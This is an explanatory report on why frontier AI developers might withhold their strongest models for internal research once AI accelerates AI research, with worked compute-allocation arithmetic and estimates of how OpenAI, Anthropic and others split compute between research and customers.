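# Why AI developers might keep their best models for internal use once AI speeds up AI research

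## What it means to keep a frontier model internal

A frontier developer is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. These companies sell access to their models and also use them on their own projects, often before customers can try them. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of AI company staff, academics and officials, found that this practice is well established. Increasingly, the in-house work is building the next model. This gives a developer a reason to hold back its best model, since a model that speeds up the company's research may be worth more there than on the market.

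Internal deployment means that a company uses a model it made for its own work, whether or not customers also have access. Some researchers reserve the term for systems that nobody outside the company can use. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) reject that narrower definition because it excludes models that a company sells but also uses for sensitive internal work. Under the narrower definition, a model would stop counting as internally deployed on the day of its launch, even if the company's engineers kept using it as before. Withholding a model means using it internally while choosing not to give customers access.

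### From training to general access

Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic launched on 9 November 2026, went through the usual stages. The first is training, which ties up large amounts of compute, the computing capacity of AI chips. A frontier training run can last three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). For much of that time the developer spends money on the model without earning any from it.

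Internal use can start before development ends. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), its engineers used Mythos 5.2 before release for software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. A developer can also have a model generate training data, evaluate other models, do safety research or maintain the systems that run training. One company employee at the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe had used internal tools to build around a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made alone. Before release, the model brings in no direct revenue, and rivals cannot use it.

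Testing overlaps with internal use. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, recorded its observations of an early version of Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, nearly seven weeks before the launch. Such access is brief. METR had ten business days with the preceding version, Mythos 5.1, plus benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic employee. Testing shows the developer what the model can do and which safeguards it needs.

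The next stage is limited release, in which only a short list of approved customers or agencies gets access. For example, organisations that work on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos 5.2. The developer earns some income and sees how the model performs for outside users, while most potential users, including rivals, still have no access. In a general release, anyone can use the model. Claude Fable 5.2, released on the same day as Mythos 5.2, is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, and it is available to anyone for $8 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $40 per million output tokens. After general release, the developer can sell as much as demand and its chips allow, and it has to set compute aside for inference, which means running a trained model to produce answers or do work.

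A developer may give a model to selected partners without making it generally available. In April 2026 Anthropic decided against general release of Claude Mythos Preview. In the system card, which sets out the model's abilities and test results, Anthropic attributed the decision to the model's large increase in capabilities. It gave a limited set of partners access for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's own staff used the model heavily for coding and data generation, according to the company's risk report on it. General customers got a model of that class in June, when Anthropic released Fable 5 with automatic filters over its riskier abilities. Anthropic reported at the launch that Fable 5 scored about as well as its restricted twin, Mythos 5, on tasks that do not trigger those filters.

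Release delay is the time between a model's first serious internal use and its general availability. The capability gap is the difference in ability between the best internal model and the best public model at a given time. OpenAI had such a gap in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 but did not plan to release for months another model that had reached gold-medal level in a leading mathematics competition. In *The Hidden AI Frontier*, Acharya and Delaney treat this as an example of a growing pattern.

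The capability gap between a developer's internal and public models can widen even if the delay before release stays the same. Suppose a developer always releases a model two months after first using it internally, and its research then triples in speed. The delay is still two months, but the gap now equals what used to be six months of progress. A wider gap by itself is therefore weak evidence that a company has decided to withhold anything.

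### Unfinished, late, or never for sale

A company may be using a model that outsiders cannot buy, and this can have several explanations. The model may not be ready for release. Mythos 5.2 was a clear example in September, when METR had an early version and Anthropic was still preparing the launch. The product arrived within weeks.

OpenAI had always meant to sell GPT-6 Astra, but the model was late. Axios reported in mid-August that OpenAI was slowing the release because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). The same concern slowed work inside the company, where from 7 August staff could run Astra only in higher-security research environments, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). By 8 September, OpenAI was presenting the model to the public as a major step forward (Friar, *The Work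 Now Within Reach*, 2026).

Anthropic never meant to sell "Model 2", which it disclosed in August 2026. The company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions of models that it does not intend to release, but staff used Model 2 heavily for coding, agentic work (multi-step tasks that a model carries out by itself) and data generation. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) noted that it led Mythos 5 by only about a month's progress on a general capability index. On a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8% against Mythos 5's 50.3%. He thought that Model 2 might be too specialised or too dangerous to sell, or that Anthropic might worry about accelerating others. Anthropic has not said which of these reasons applies, if any. The reason matters because keeping a good product from competitors would be much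 more interesting than not selling a research model that would make a poor product.

A model can also move from one category to another. Anthropic wrote that it did not "currently" have plans to release Model 2, so it could still release the model later.

### How AI speeds up AI research

Toner and colleagues divide AI research into the work of engineers and the work of scientists. Engineers write code, keep experiments from crashing and fix bugs. Scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide which ideas deserve compute. Models have taken over much more of the engineering than of the science. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025.

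Models are also good at running experiments towards a goal that somebody else has set. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved a speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. Unlike in much of research, the goal and how it is scored are fixed in advance.

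Choosing what to try next remains mostly human work. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had gone off course and asked its models to propose the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's choice 64% of the time. Because Anthropic had picked moments when the human choice left room for improvement, the figure can be used to track progress between models but does not show that Claude chooses better than people in general. At OpenAI, high-level planning still made up a minimal fraction of coding agents' output in the period to August 2026.

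The research multiplier is how many times faster research advances with AI help than without it. At a multiplier of 2, a year's progress takes six months. The multiplier differs from the productivity of individual researchers, which can rise much faster. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic suspected that the true figure was somewhat lower. In August the company still put the speedup of its research as a whole below 2, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), though SiliconANGLE noted that it was less confident of this than before.

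The two figures can both be right, because research needs compute as well as labour, and faster workers do not bring more chips. How much labour it takes to double the pace is in dispute. METR (2026), in a July note on Anthropic's researchers, offered a guess of about 3.5 times. Redwood Research, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026), guessed about 5 times, and criticised Anthropic's own estimate, which implied something near 40. A rough formula shows how much hangs on this. Suppose that, with compute fixed, the research multiplier *M* depends on the labour speedup *L* as

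*M* = *L*<sup>*a*</sup>

where a smaller *a* means that compute is the tighter constraint. The three estimates imply values for *a* of about 0.55, 0.43 and 0.19. A fourfold labour speedup then gives a research multiplier of about 2.2, 1.8 or 1.3. None of the three need have had this exact formula in mind, but the spread is wide enough to change what a developer should do with its best model.

By late summer 2026, models were doing a substantial share of research and development with little supervision. At Anthropic, the share that AI systems completed with only high-level human oversight rose from 1% in March to 26% in August, according to company figures that Chan and colleagues cite. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of an agent's running time each) for every human workday. Before June, agents had logged fewer workdays than humans. This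 ratio measures effort rather than results, so it includes time agents spend on dead ends. OpenAI also found that a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

The models have fallen short at invention. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked recent frontier models to come up with a training technique as good as one that human researchers had just published and that the models had never seen. The models could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, but their best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain. This was an early version of the test and covered one technique, but the result is consistent with two case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026), where agents could do the engineering but struggled with critical parts of the research itself. METR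 also thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development.

### The argument for keeping the best model inside

The case that developers will hold their best models back has four steps.

1. A developer's best model speeds up its research, and so brings the next model sooner.
2. Compute is scarce, and a chip that is answering customers cannot run the company's experiments at the same time.
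3. Release helps rivals. They can use the model in their own research, or train a model of their own on its outputs, a practice known as distillation.
4. So, as models get better at research, developers gain more by keeping the best one inside for longer.

The first step does not support the conclusion without the second and third, because a developer can sell access to a model and still use it for its own research. The developer gives something up by releasing the model only if serving customers takes chips away from research or if access strengthens a competitor.

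There is some evidence for both. When security restrictions in August cut Astra-class models' share of computing in part of OpenAI's research by 59.2% in a week, work on other models absorbed about 85% of the freed capacity, so the researchers evidently had other uses for it. As for rivals, Anthropic built limits into Fable 5 that make it less effective at helping to develop frontier models, and explained in the system card that it did not want to accelerate competitors who break its terms of service. Such limits also offer a way around the third step, since a company that can limit the capabilities most useful to rivals has less reason to withhold the whole model from the market.

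The strength of the argument depends on how much AI speeds up research. If AI makes research 1.3 times as fast, a few months of exclusive use gives a developer a modest lead, which could easily be worth less than the lost sales. If research is 5 or 10 times as fast, the lead would be much larger and could outweigh those losses. The argument therefore applies more to the next few years than to 2026. Developers are trying to reach these larger speedups, and OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

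Several pressures discourage developers from keeping their best models internal. Chips and training runs are expensive, and the money comes from customers and from investors who want to see products. A developer that delays release may lose customers to one that doesn't, and may struggle to recruit people who want the world to use what they build. Selling a smaller model, or a product built on the best one, may partly relieve these pressures. Safety concerns, government pressure and the law don't clearly favor either keeping a model internal or releasing it, because a rule or danger that keeps a model from the public can also restrict its use inside the company, as happened with Astra.

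## Why compute can be worth more in research than in sales

Once a developer has paid for its chips, they cost about the same however it uses them, so the cost of using them for research is the income they would have earned from customers, which economists call an opportunity cost. Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*, an essay from April 2026, gives Microsoft as an example. Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, fell short of investors' growth expectations even though customers wanted more capacity than it had to sell. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, told investors that new AI chips went first to the company's own software products, then to research and development, and that Azure got the remainder. She said Azure's growth would have been above 40% if it had received all the AI chips that came online over two quarters.

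Microsoft put its own products ahead of research. A frontier developer whose models speed up research may have reason to put research first, and simple arithmetic helps show when.

### How much compute to move inside

Suppose a developer has a fixed amount of compute and divides it between research and customers. It should keep moving capacity into research as long as the extra research is worth more than the lost sales. The best split is the one at which

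*V* × *g*′(*R*) = *p*

where

- *R* is the compute in research, in percentage points of the developer's total;
- *g*(*R*) is the pace of research, with the present pace set at 1;
- *g*′(*R*) is how much the pace rises when research gets one more point of compute;
- *V* is what a year of research at the present pace is worth to the developer, in dollars;
- *p* is the yearly profit that the same point of compute would earn from customers.

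The developer gains by moving chips to internal use if the left side is larger, and by selling more if the right side is larger. Because the developer pays for the chips either way, *p* is close to the revenue the chips bring in from sales.

The formula needs some assumption about how the pace depends on compute. A simple one is

*g*(*R*) = (*R* / *R*<sub>0</sub>)<sup>*b*</sup>

where *R*<sub>0</sub> is the present amount of research compute. The exponent *b* does for compute what *a* did for labour in the earlier formula for the research multiplier: the closer it is to 1, the more an extra chip helps.

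An imaginary developer earns $60 billion a year and splits its compute evenly between customers and research. If it moves 10% of its total compute from customers to research, research's share rises from 50% to 60%, which gives research 20% more compute. If *b* is one half, the pace of research rises with the square root of research compute. The square root of 1.2 is about 1.095, so research goes about 9.5% faster. The customers' share falls from 50% to 40%, and if revenue falls in proportion, the developer loses $12 billion a year.

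After a year at the higher pace, the developer is about 35 days ahead of where it would have been. Those 35 days are worth $12 billion if *V* is about $126 billion, more than twice the company's revenue. If, for example, the lead lasts for one year and then disappears, the developer gains 9.5% of whatever a year of research adds to its annual revenue. It breaks even if a year of research adds $126 billion, which would roughly triple its revenue. If the lead lasts three years, $42 billion is enough.

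AI developers are more likely than most businesses to meet that requirement. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in early 2026 that his company's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year. But some of that growth must have come from extra chips and from customers discovering what existing models could do, and faster research would not have made those gains come sooner.

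The answer depends heavily on the exponent:

| Exponent *b* | Gain in research pace | Lead after one year | *V* needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4.7% | 17 days | $257 billion |
| 0.5 | 9.5% | 35 days | $126 billion |
| 0.75 | 14.7% | 53 days | $82 billion |
| 1 | 20% | 73 days | $60 billion |

The result depends just as much on the value of a year of research. The move loses money in every row if that year is worth $50 billion and makes money in every row if it is worth $500 billion. Even with an exponent of 0.25, the gain in the second case is about $23 billion, nearly twice the cost.

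Outsiders cannot measure *b* directly, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) offers an indirect way to estimate it. An exponent of this kind is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%. If a company buys its inputs in the most cost-effective mix, each input's elasticity equals its share of spending. The paper cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up around a third of the cost of training models. If compute accounted for most of the rest, *b* would be near two-thirds. The previous section's guesses about labour put *a* between 0.19 and 0.55. If doubling both labour and compute doubles the pace of research, *a* and *b* add up to 1, which puts *b* between 0.45 and 0.81. Duplicated effort would lower these numbers, and a company's spending shares reflect only its own beliefs about what works.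 Still, one half seems a fairly cautious choice for *b*.

The best split is also very sensitive to *V*. With *b* at one half, an even split is right if *V* is $120 billion. At $150 billion the developer should put 78% of its compute into research, and at $170 billion it should stop serving customers altogether. The split shifts this quickly because the example treats every customer as equally valuable. A real developer would first cut off the users who pay least for the capacity they use. If the first 10 percentage points of compute it withdrew earned only half the average, the move would cost $6 billion, and *V* would need to be only $63 billion to justify it. Further cuts would cost more because they would affect more valuable customers. A real company would therefore probably make the first cuts sooner than the example suggests, but stop well before it had cut off every customer.

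### What changes when AI does the research

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that automating AI research will lead developers to favour internal use. AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable labour a frontier developer employs. If a model can do their work, the company can run many copies and go from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions. Research would then accelerate dramatically, and income from selling access might soon look small compared with what the company could achieve by using its systems itself.

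The formula helps explain why automation makes compute more valuable in research. While people do the research, extra chips mostly allow more experiments. Once AI does the labour, extra chips can also run more AI researchers. Doubling research compute then doubles both inputs, so the exponent on compute rises from *b* towards *a* + *b*, which is 1 if doubling both inputs doubles the pace of research. In the example, this cuts the break-even value of a year's research from $126 billion to $60 billion, even if the prize for better models has not changed.

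AI labour is also cheap compared with the people it might replace. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-August 2026 OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of compute a day to run agents. Mink notes in the newsletter The Rundown AI that this figure is at API prices, which are what outside customers pay. It therefore roughly measures the sales OpenAI gave up, provided that customers would have bought the capacity. Over 250 working days it comes to about $150,000 per researcher. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) guessed that $100,000 of compute might replace $1 million of researchers' pay.

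That guess would put research ahead of sales, but not by an enormous margin. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, put the cost of compute at $10–15 million a year per megawatt of power draw, a common measure of a data centre's size. He said Anthropic's revenue had reached as much as $50 million per megawatt. At those rates, $100,000 of compute brings in between $330,000 and $500,000 from customers. Research would beat that with a return of ten to one, but not with three to one.

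OpenAI has found more uses for AI labour. Cunningham and colleagues cite its July 2026 statement that the share of research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months, though they assume that AI labour was still a small part of research spending. The extra compute may have been taken from other research rather than from customers.

A second reason for the balance to shift is that gains can compound. A better model does better research, which produces a better model sooner. When a quantity called the returns to research effort is above 1, the AI workforce grows fast enough to more than make up for the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If the value stayed in that range after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared, research would become ten times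 as fast within about a year and a half. At that pace, a 35-day lead would equal nearly a year of progress at today's speed.

AI research does not yet seem to have reached that point. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress would accelerate without any growth in human labour or compute if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of model ability, raised research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since early 2025. Even this figure relies on the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's employees reported, which the economists consider very likely too high. They also think the effect per point has been growing, so the 9% average may understate the effect of the newest models.

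Stix and colleagues think that the first company to build AI with human-level general ability could gain an advantage that its competitors never overcome. If so, a small lead can be worth a great deal. If winning is worth $1 trillion, the $12 billion in the example pays for itself if it raises the developer's chance of winning by 1.2 percentage points. This assumes that rivals don't respond. If they all move 10 points of compute into research too, each company gives up revenue and nobody's position improves. A developer might still feel forced to do it, because it could fall behind if it alone held back.

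### What limits the value of more research compute

Amodei disputes that companies should keep increasing the share of compute they devote to research. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he described a company that spends $100 billion a year on compute and considers raising the research share from 50% to 70%, which would give it 1.4 times as much research compute. But he expects returns to be logarithmic, with each doubling of compute bringing a similar improvement, so the extra $20 billion would improve results much less than the first $20 billion. The money might be better spent on serving customers or hiring better engineers.

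The extra compute looks even smaller next to ordinary growth. Amodei estimated that the industry's compute was roughly tripling every year. A developer growing at that rate would have 1.4 times as much research compute in under four months without changing how it splits compute between research and sales. Four months could be decisive in a close race, but otherwise the developer loses much less by waiting than by turning customers away.

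Experiments are the other main limit, because AI researchers need chips to test their ideas as well as to run. According to Chan and colleagues, if models reached expert level at today's running costs, one developer's current compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. Frontier companies now employ thousands. Under the earlier formula, a thousandfold increase in labour would make research about 46 times as fast using METR's guess about labour, 20 times using Redwood Research's, and 4 times using the figure implied by Anthropic's. Even the lowest of these is probably too optimistic, because the formula holds compute for experiments fixed, while an AI workforce of that size would use all the developer's chips.

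Nobody knows how soon a shortage of experiments would start to slow AI research. Chan and colleagues report that a software-driven explosion looks impossible if the compute needed for useful experiments grows in proportion to the largest training runs. It may not grow that way, since researchers can already predict some larger-scale results from small experiments. Cunningham and Parker Whitfill reviewed the possible bottlenecks in a note for METR (2026) and did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. At OpenAI, experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, as agents spread and more compute became available, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. So agents had not yet crowded out experiments there, although compute could become a tighter constraint as other bottlenecks ease.

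A shortage of experiments makes AI researchers less useful, because many of them would be waiting for results, but it makes chips in research more useful, because they allow more experiments to run. In terms of the exponents, *a* is small and *b* is large. A developer in this position has good reason to take compute away from customers, but rather less reason to think that its best model gives it a decisive advantage. If labour is the main constraint instead, the model matters more and the extra chips matter less. The case for buying up compute therefore rests on somewhat different facts from the case for guarding the model, though people often make the two together.

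Customer demand can also rise. A model that can replace an AI researcher can probably replace many other expensive workers, so *p* rises along with *V*. Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, described a company with about 20 gigawatts of compute, where each gigawatt could earn $100 billion a year from customers. Raising the share used for training from 60% to 70% would mean giving up $200 billion a year. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, research would go about 8% faster, so a year of progress would have to be worth about $2.5 trillion to justify the move.

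Dylan Patel predicted that AI companies would use a shrinking share of their compute to serve customers, a view he said few others hold. He thinks their executives and boards would rather build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work) than pay dividends, because they expect it to be far more profitable. He acknowledged that the companies are not calculating future cash flows, so his prediction rests mostly on what he believes their leaders want.

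### Selling less does not mean withholding the best model

The argument so far concerns how much capacity a developer sells and has very little bearing on which model it should sell. Suppose the company in the example has moved its 10 points into research and has 40 left for customers. It still wants those 40 points to earn as much as possible, and the best model will often earn the most.

Scarce capacity can be a reason to sell the best model at a higher price. The company's 40 points bring in $48 billion at the old rate. If it earned 25% more from each point, its revenue would return to $60 billion and it would keep the extra research. It could do this by dropping low-paying users and offering its strongest model to customers who will pay a lot for it.

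Anthropic did something like this with Mythos Preview. Stratechery points out that the company was already short of compute for its existing models and that wide access would have made the shortage worse, especially on subscriptions that do not charge by use. Giving access to a limited number of wealthy organisations eased the problem. Anthropic's stated reason was security, and the two explanations are compatible. But the shortage explains only why access was narrow. Partners were using the model all along, so Anthropic was not keeping it purely for internal use.

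Developers can sell privileged access in other ways. According to Dylan Patel, the trading firm Jane Street has an exclusive contract with OpenAI for an especially fast mode of GPT-5.6. He believes Jane Street makes much more from the model than it pays for access. If he is right, OpenAI could charge such customers more, and it would do better by keeping the capacity only if its own use were worth more than that higher price.

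Developers sometimes say they haven't released a model because they lack the chips to serve it. In August 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had better models than GPT-5 but "we just can't offer them, because we don't have the capacity" (Fortune, 2025). That is a good reason to keep a model out of a product with a huge user base, where an expensive model could need more chips than the company has. It is a less convincing reason to sell no access at all, because OpenAI could have charged more or limited the number of users. A shortage of chips alone justifies selling no access only if the model needs so many chips that even the keenest customers won't pay enough to cover the cost, or if sales would be too small to justify the work of preparing a release.

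Withholding the model also makes the remaining capacity less valuable. Before GPT-6 Astra came out, Dylan Patel warned that developers' revenue per megawatt could stall or even fall if they held back their strongest models, because other companies' models would become competitive again. This lowers *p* in the formula, so the developer gives up less revenue when it moves more chips into research. A company that withholds a model for safety reasons could therefore end up with more compute for research as a side effect, and an observer might wrongly conclude that this was why it withheld the model.

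The argument so far explains why a developer might sell less, but it explains withholding the best model only if outside access also hurts the developer in some way besides using up chips. The most obvious harm is that access helps rivals. *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)* suggests a broader one, based on financial trading. When a second firm learns a profitable trick, competition shrinks the total profit the two firms have to share. If an AI model's value works the same way, a developer may earn more by using it alone than any set of customers could afford to pay.

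This is plausible for trading and AI research, where users compete for the same gains, but much less plausible for most of the economy. A developer's research doesn't become less valuable when a hospital uses its model to schedule operations or a manufacturer uses it to write software for its machines. The premise supports keeping the model from competitors, or switching off the abilities that would help them, but a stronger argument is needed to justify keeping it from everyone.

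### Using today's sales to buy tomorrow's chips

The calculation so far has also held total compute fixed, but over a longer period, customers help to pay for more of it. Amodei said that no company puts all its compute into training because a company without revenue could not raise money, sign data centre deals or buy more compute the next year.

At Patel's figure of $50 million in revenue per megawatt, the imaginary developer needs 1,200 megawatts to earn its $60 billion, and the 10 points it is considering moving to research are 240 megawatts. If it leaves those with customers, it earns $12 billion from them. At $10–15 million per megawatt, that would rent 800 to 1,200 megawatts for the following year, leaving aside the company's other expenses. So by waiting a year, the developer could have more than three times as much extra research compute. Patel, who expects research to take a growing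 share, said that the only reason to keep so much compute for customers is to pay for a larger training fleet.

This reply works only if chips are for sale at close to the present price. Patel explained that buyers contract for most compute well before it is built, and that suppliers of chipmaking equipment are slow to expand. Capacity that is ready immediately can cost far more. He said SpaceX had sold some for $25–40 million per megawatt. At $40 million, the developer's $12 billion would rent 300 megawatts, not much more than the 240 it could have used immediately. If the price of extra compute rises to what the developer's customers pay for its existing compute, the developer gains nothing by selling capacity to buy more.

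Developers may still have plenty of chips to bid for. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. A company with enough revenue could outbid some of the other users. Patel expected OpenAI and Anthropic to do this and take as much as 40% to 50% of new compute in 2027. But he thought they would have to pay $25–50 million per megawatt to get around 70% of new compute in 2028, so they would get less compute for their money as they grew.

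Even if selling access to a model would raise enough money to buy more compute, that compute could arrive too late. Amodei said that it takes a year or two to build or reserve a data centre. If automated research became ten times as fast in a year and a half, chips ordered at the start might arrive after most of the race was over. A developer that expected this would want to use every chip it already had for research, and would care little about what next year's revenue could buy.

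A developer that turns customers away to speed up its research would still have to pay for the chips it had already ordered. Amodei said that if Anthropic committed to $1 trillion of compute a year and its revenue came in at $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. Being wrong by a year about when the revenue would arrive could be enough to bankrupt it. A developer that puts research ahead of sales is making a similar bet on timing, with less income to cover its costs if the breakthrough comes late.

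## How developers divide their compute in practice

In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute for research, including training new models, and half for serving customers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Research took a larger share in 2024, so the share for customers grew while OpenAI's models were getting better at research. This is only weak evidence against the case for internal use, because AI was not yet speeding up research much.

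### OpenAI in 2024 and 2025

The 2024 figures come from documents that OpenAI shared with investors that September, which list $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute. OpenAI was spreading the research cost over several years, so Epoch AI assumed a two-year spread and doubled the $1 billion. Research and training then come to $5 billion, or 74% of the total. The share would be 69% without this adjustment and 77% with a three-year spread. The figures for the last quarter of 2024 were still projections, but only a very large error would bring the share close to half.

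*AI Chip Users Documentation* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that research accounted for about $8 billion of OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion cloud bill in 2025. An earlier Epoch AI article used a projection of about $9 billion for research, which would make the share 55%. OpenAI's audited accounts, made public by the press, provide a rough check on the total. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, notes that close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier.

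OpenAI's spending on research compute rose by about 60%, but research's share of compute spending fell because spending on inference more than quadrupled. Epoch AI estimates that the company's total compute grew from the equivalent of 386,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2024 to about 1.7 million a year later, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. If the spending shares also apply to chips, the compute available to researchers roughly tripled, from the equivalent of about 285,000 H100s to 870,000, while OpenAI also gained the capacity to serve far more customers.

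These estimates leave out the chips that Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Epoch AI thinks including them might add 25% to OpenAI's compute, and at most 50%. Research would then account for 40% of the total, or a third if the increase were 50%. But OpenAI could not have moved those chips to research, so the even split better reflects what the company chose.

### Other developers

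| Developer and period | Research and training | Serving customers | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | about 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

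The last three rows use a breakdown by Epoch AI. The Anthropic figures come from press reports near the end of the year. Anthropic reportedly had a 40% gross margin on $4.5 billion of revenue, and Epoch AI treated the other 60% as the cost of inference. That estimate would be too high if some of the 60% went to things other than compute, and too low if the margin left out the cost of serving free users. Still, the two parts of the breakdown add up to $6.8 billion, which matches a separate report of Anthropic's cloud spending.

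The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai are more reliable because both Chinese developers had to publish detailed accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026. Neither had much revenue, and Z.ai also lets others download models and run them on their own chips, so its 95% research share is very weak evidence of whether it keeps its best work to itself.

There is no comparable split for Google DeepMind. Google said about half of its machine learning compute went to its cloud business in 2025. That half includes both chips rented to other companies and chips running Google's Gemini models for business customers. Google's consumer products use some of the other half.

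### Anthropic's 2026 filing

Anthropic had to disclose more when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. It reported $9.86 billion of compute and infrastructure expense for the third quarter, according to Sacra's company profile *Anthropic*. This figure covers more than serving customers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) puts the same combined expense at $8.945 billion for the first half of the year, when revenue was $16.3 billion.

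The total still puts some limits on the split. If serving customers had still cost 60% of revenue, as in the 2025 estimate, it would have come to $10.2 billion in the third quarter, more than the whole compute expense. So that percentage must have fallen. But it would have had to fall to 23% for research to keep its 60% share of the compute expense.

Anthropic may have shifted compute spending from research towards serving customers in 2026, as OpenAI did in 2025, but we can't tell from its total compute spending alone. Dylan Patel's figures for revenue and cost per megawatt imply that serving customers may have cost as little as 20–30% of revenue, which would have left 48–66% of compute spending for research. If serving customers cost 40% of revenue, research would have had only 31%.

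Comparing the two companies is also difficult because Anthropic pays for the chips that cloud partners use to serve its models, while OpenAI's figures leave out the equivalent chips at Microsoft. Sales through Anthropic's partners' marketplaces made up 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, according to FutureSearch's *Anthropic Revenue, ARR and Valuation Forecast, 2026 to 2027* (2026).

### What AI 2027 forecast

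AI 2027 is a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to it, forecast how the leading developer would divide its compute:

| Use of compute | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 20% | 20% | 27% | 22% |
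| Research experiments | 4% | 5% | 6% | 14% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 3% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 30% | 28% | 20% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% |

Dean called this part of the forecast "a best guess not an informed forecast". He expected customers' share of compute to fall because the developer would delay releasing models that greatly speed up its own research. Most of the extra research compute would go to experiments. The share used to run AI researchers would stay at 6% through 2027 because the developer would already have plenty of AI labour but too few chips to test ideas.

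Customers would still get much more compute. Dean expected the leading developer's compute to grow from the equivalent of 250,000 H100s in 2024 to 15 million in late 2027. Customers' 13% share of that would be about 2 million, more than twice what OpenAI was probably using for customers at the end of 2025.

### The forecast against the record

Epoch AI counts generating training data as research, so comparing its figures with Dean's table means adding up the table's first four rows. Those rows total 65% in 2024, 68% in 2025 and 70% in 2026. OpenAI's actual research share was higher in 2024, at 74%, but then fell to about half.

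Dean's forecast for 2025 underestimated the compute needed to serve customers. His allocation assumes $12.5 billion of compute spending, which would put research at $8.5 billion, close to the estimated $8 billion. It would put serving customers at $3.75 billion, but that took about $8 billion. (Elsewhere Dean puts the year's compute bill at $16 billion, in which case research spending fell short of his forecast.) Higher sales do not explain the difference, since Dean forecast $14 billion of revenue and capefearadvisors gives the audited figure as $13.07 billion. Serving customers took about twice as much compute per dollar of revenue as he had assumed.

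Dean's figures for serving customers include free users, because he checked the figures against all the text that OpenAI's models were producing. OpenAI's reported inference costs might leave out some free use, for example if the company books it as marketing. Adding that cost, or the cost of inference on Microsoft's chips, would widen the gap between the record and the forecast.

The forecast rise in experiments' share from 4% to 35% is harder to check. Epoch AI estimates that the final training runs of released models used only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, or 7% of all its compute. Dean put training runs at 40%. He may have counted large trial runs and abandoned models as training, while Epoch AI would group them with experiments, data generation and other research.

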